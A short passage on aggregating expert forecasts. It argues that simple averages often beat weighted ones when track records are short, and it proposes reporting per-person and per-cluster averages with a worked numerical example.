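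More elaborate weighting is riskier because it requires estimating people's skill and correlations. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that doing this from a short record introduces new errors, which may be why simple methods often do better. The review *Forecasting* (2020) likewise reports that plain averages of numerical forecasts often beat weighted ones. Until AI forecasters have long records, organisers could publish the average per person and the average per cluster side by side, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on who was invited. If the 16 insiders average 2032 and the 4 outsiders average 2050, the panel's date is about 2036 by the first method and 2041 by the second.
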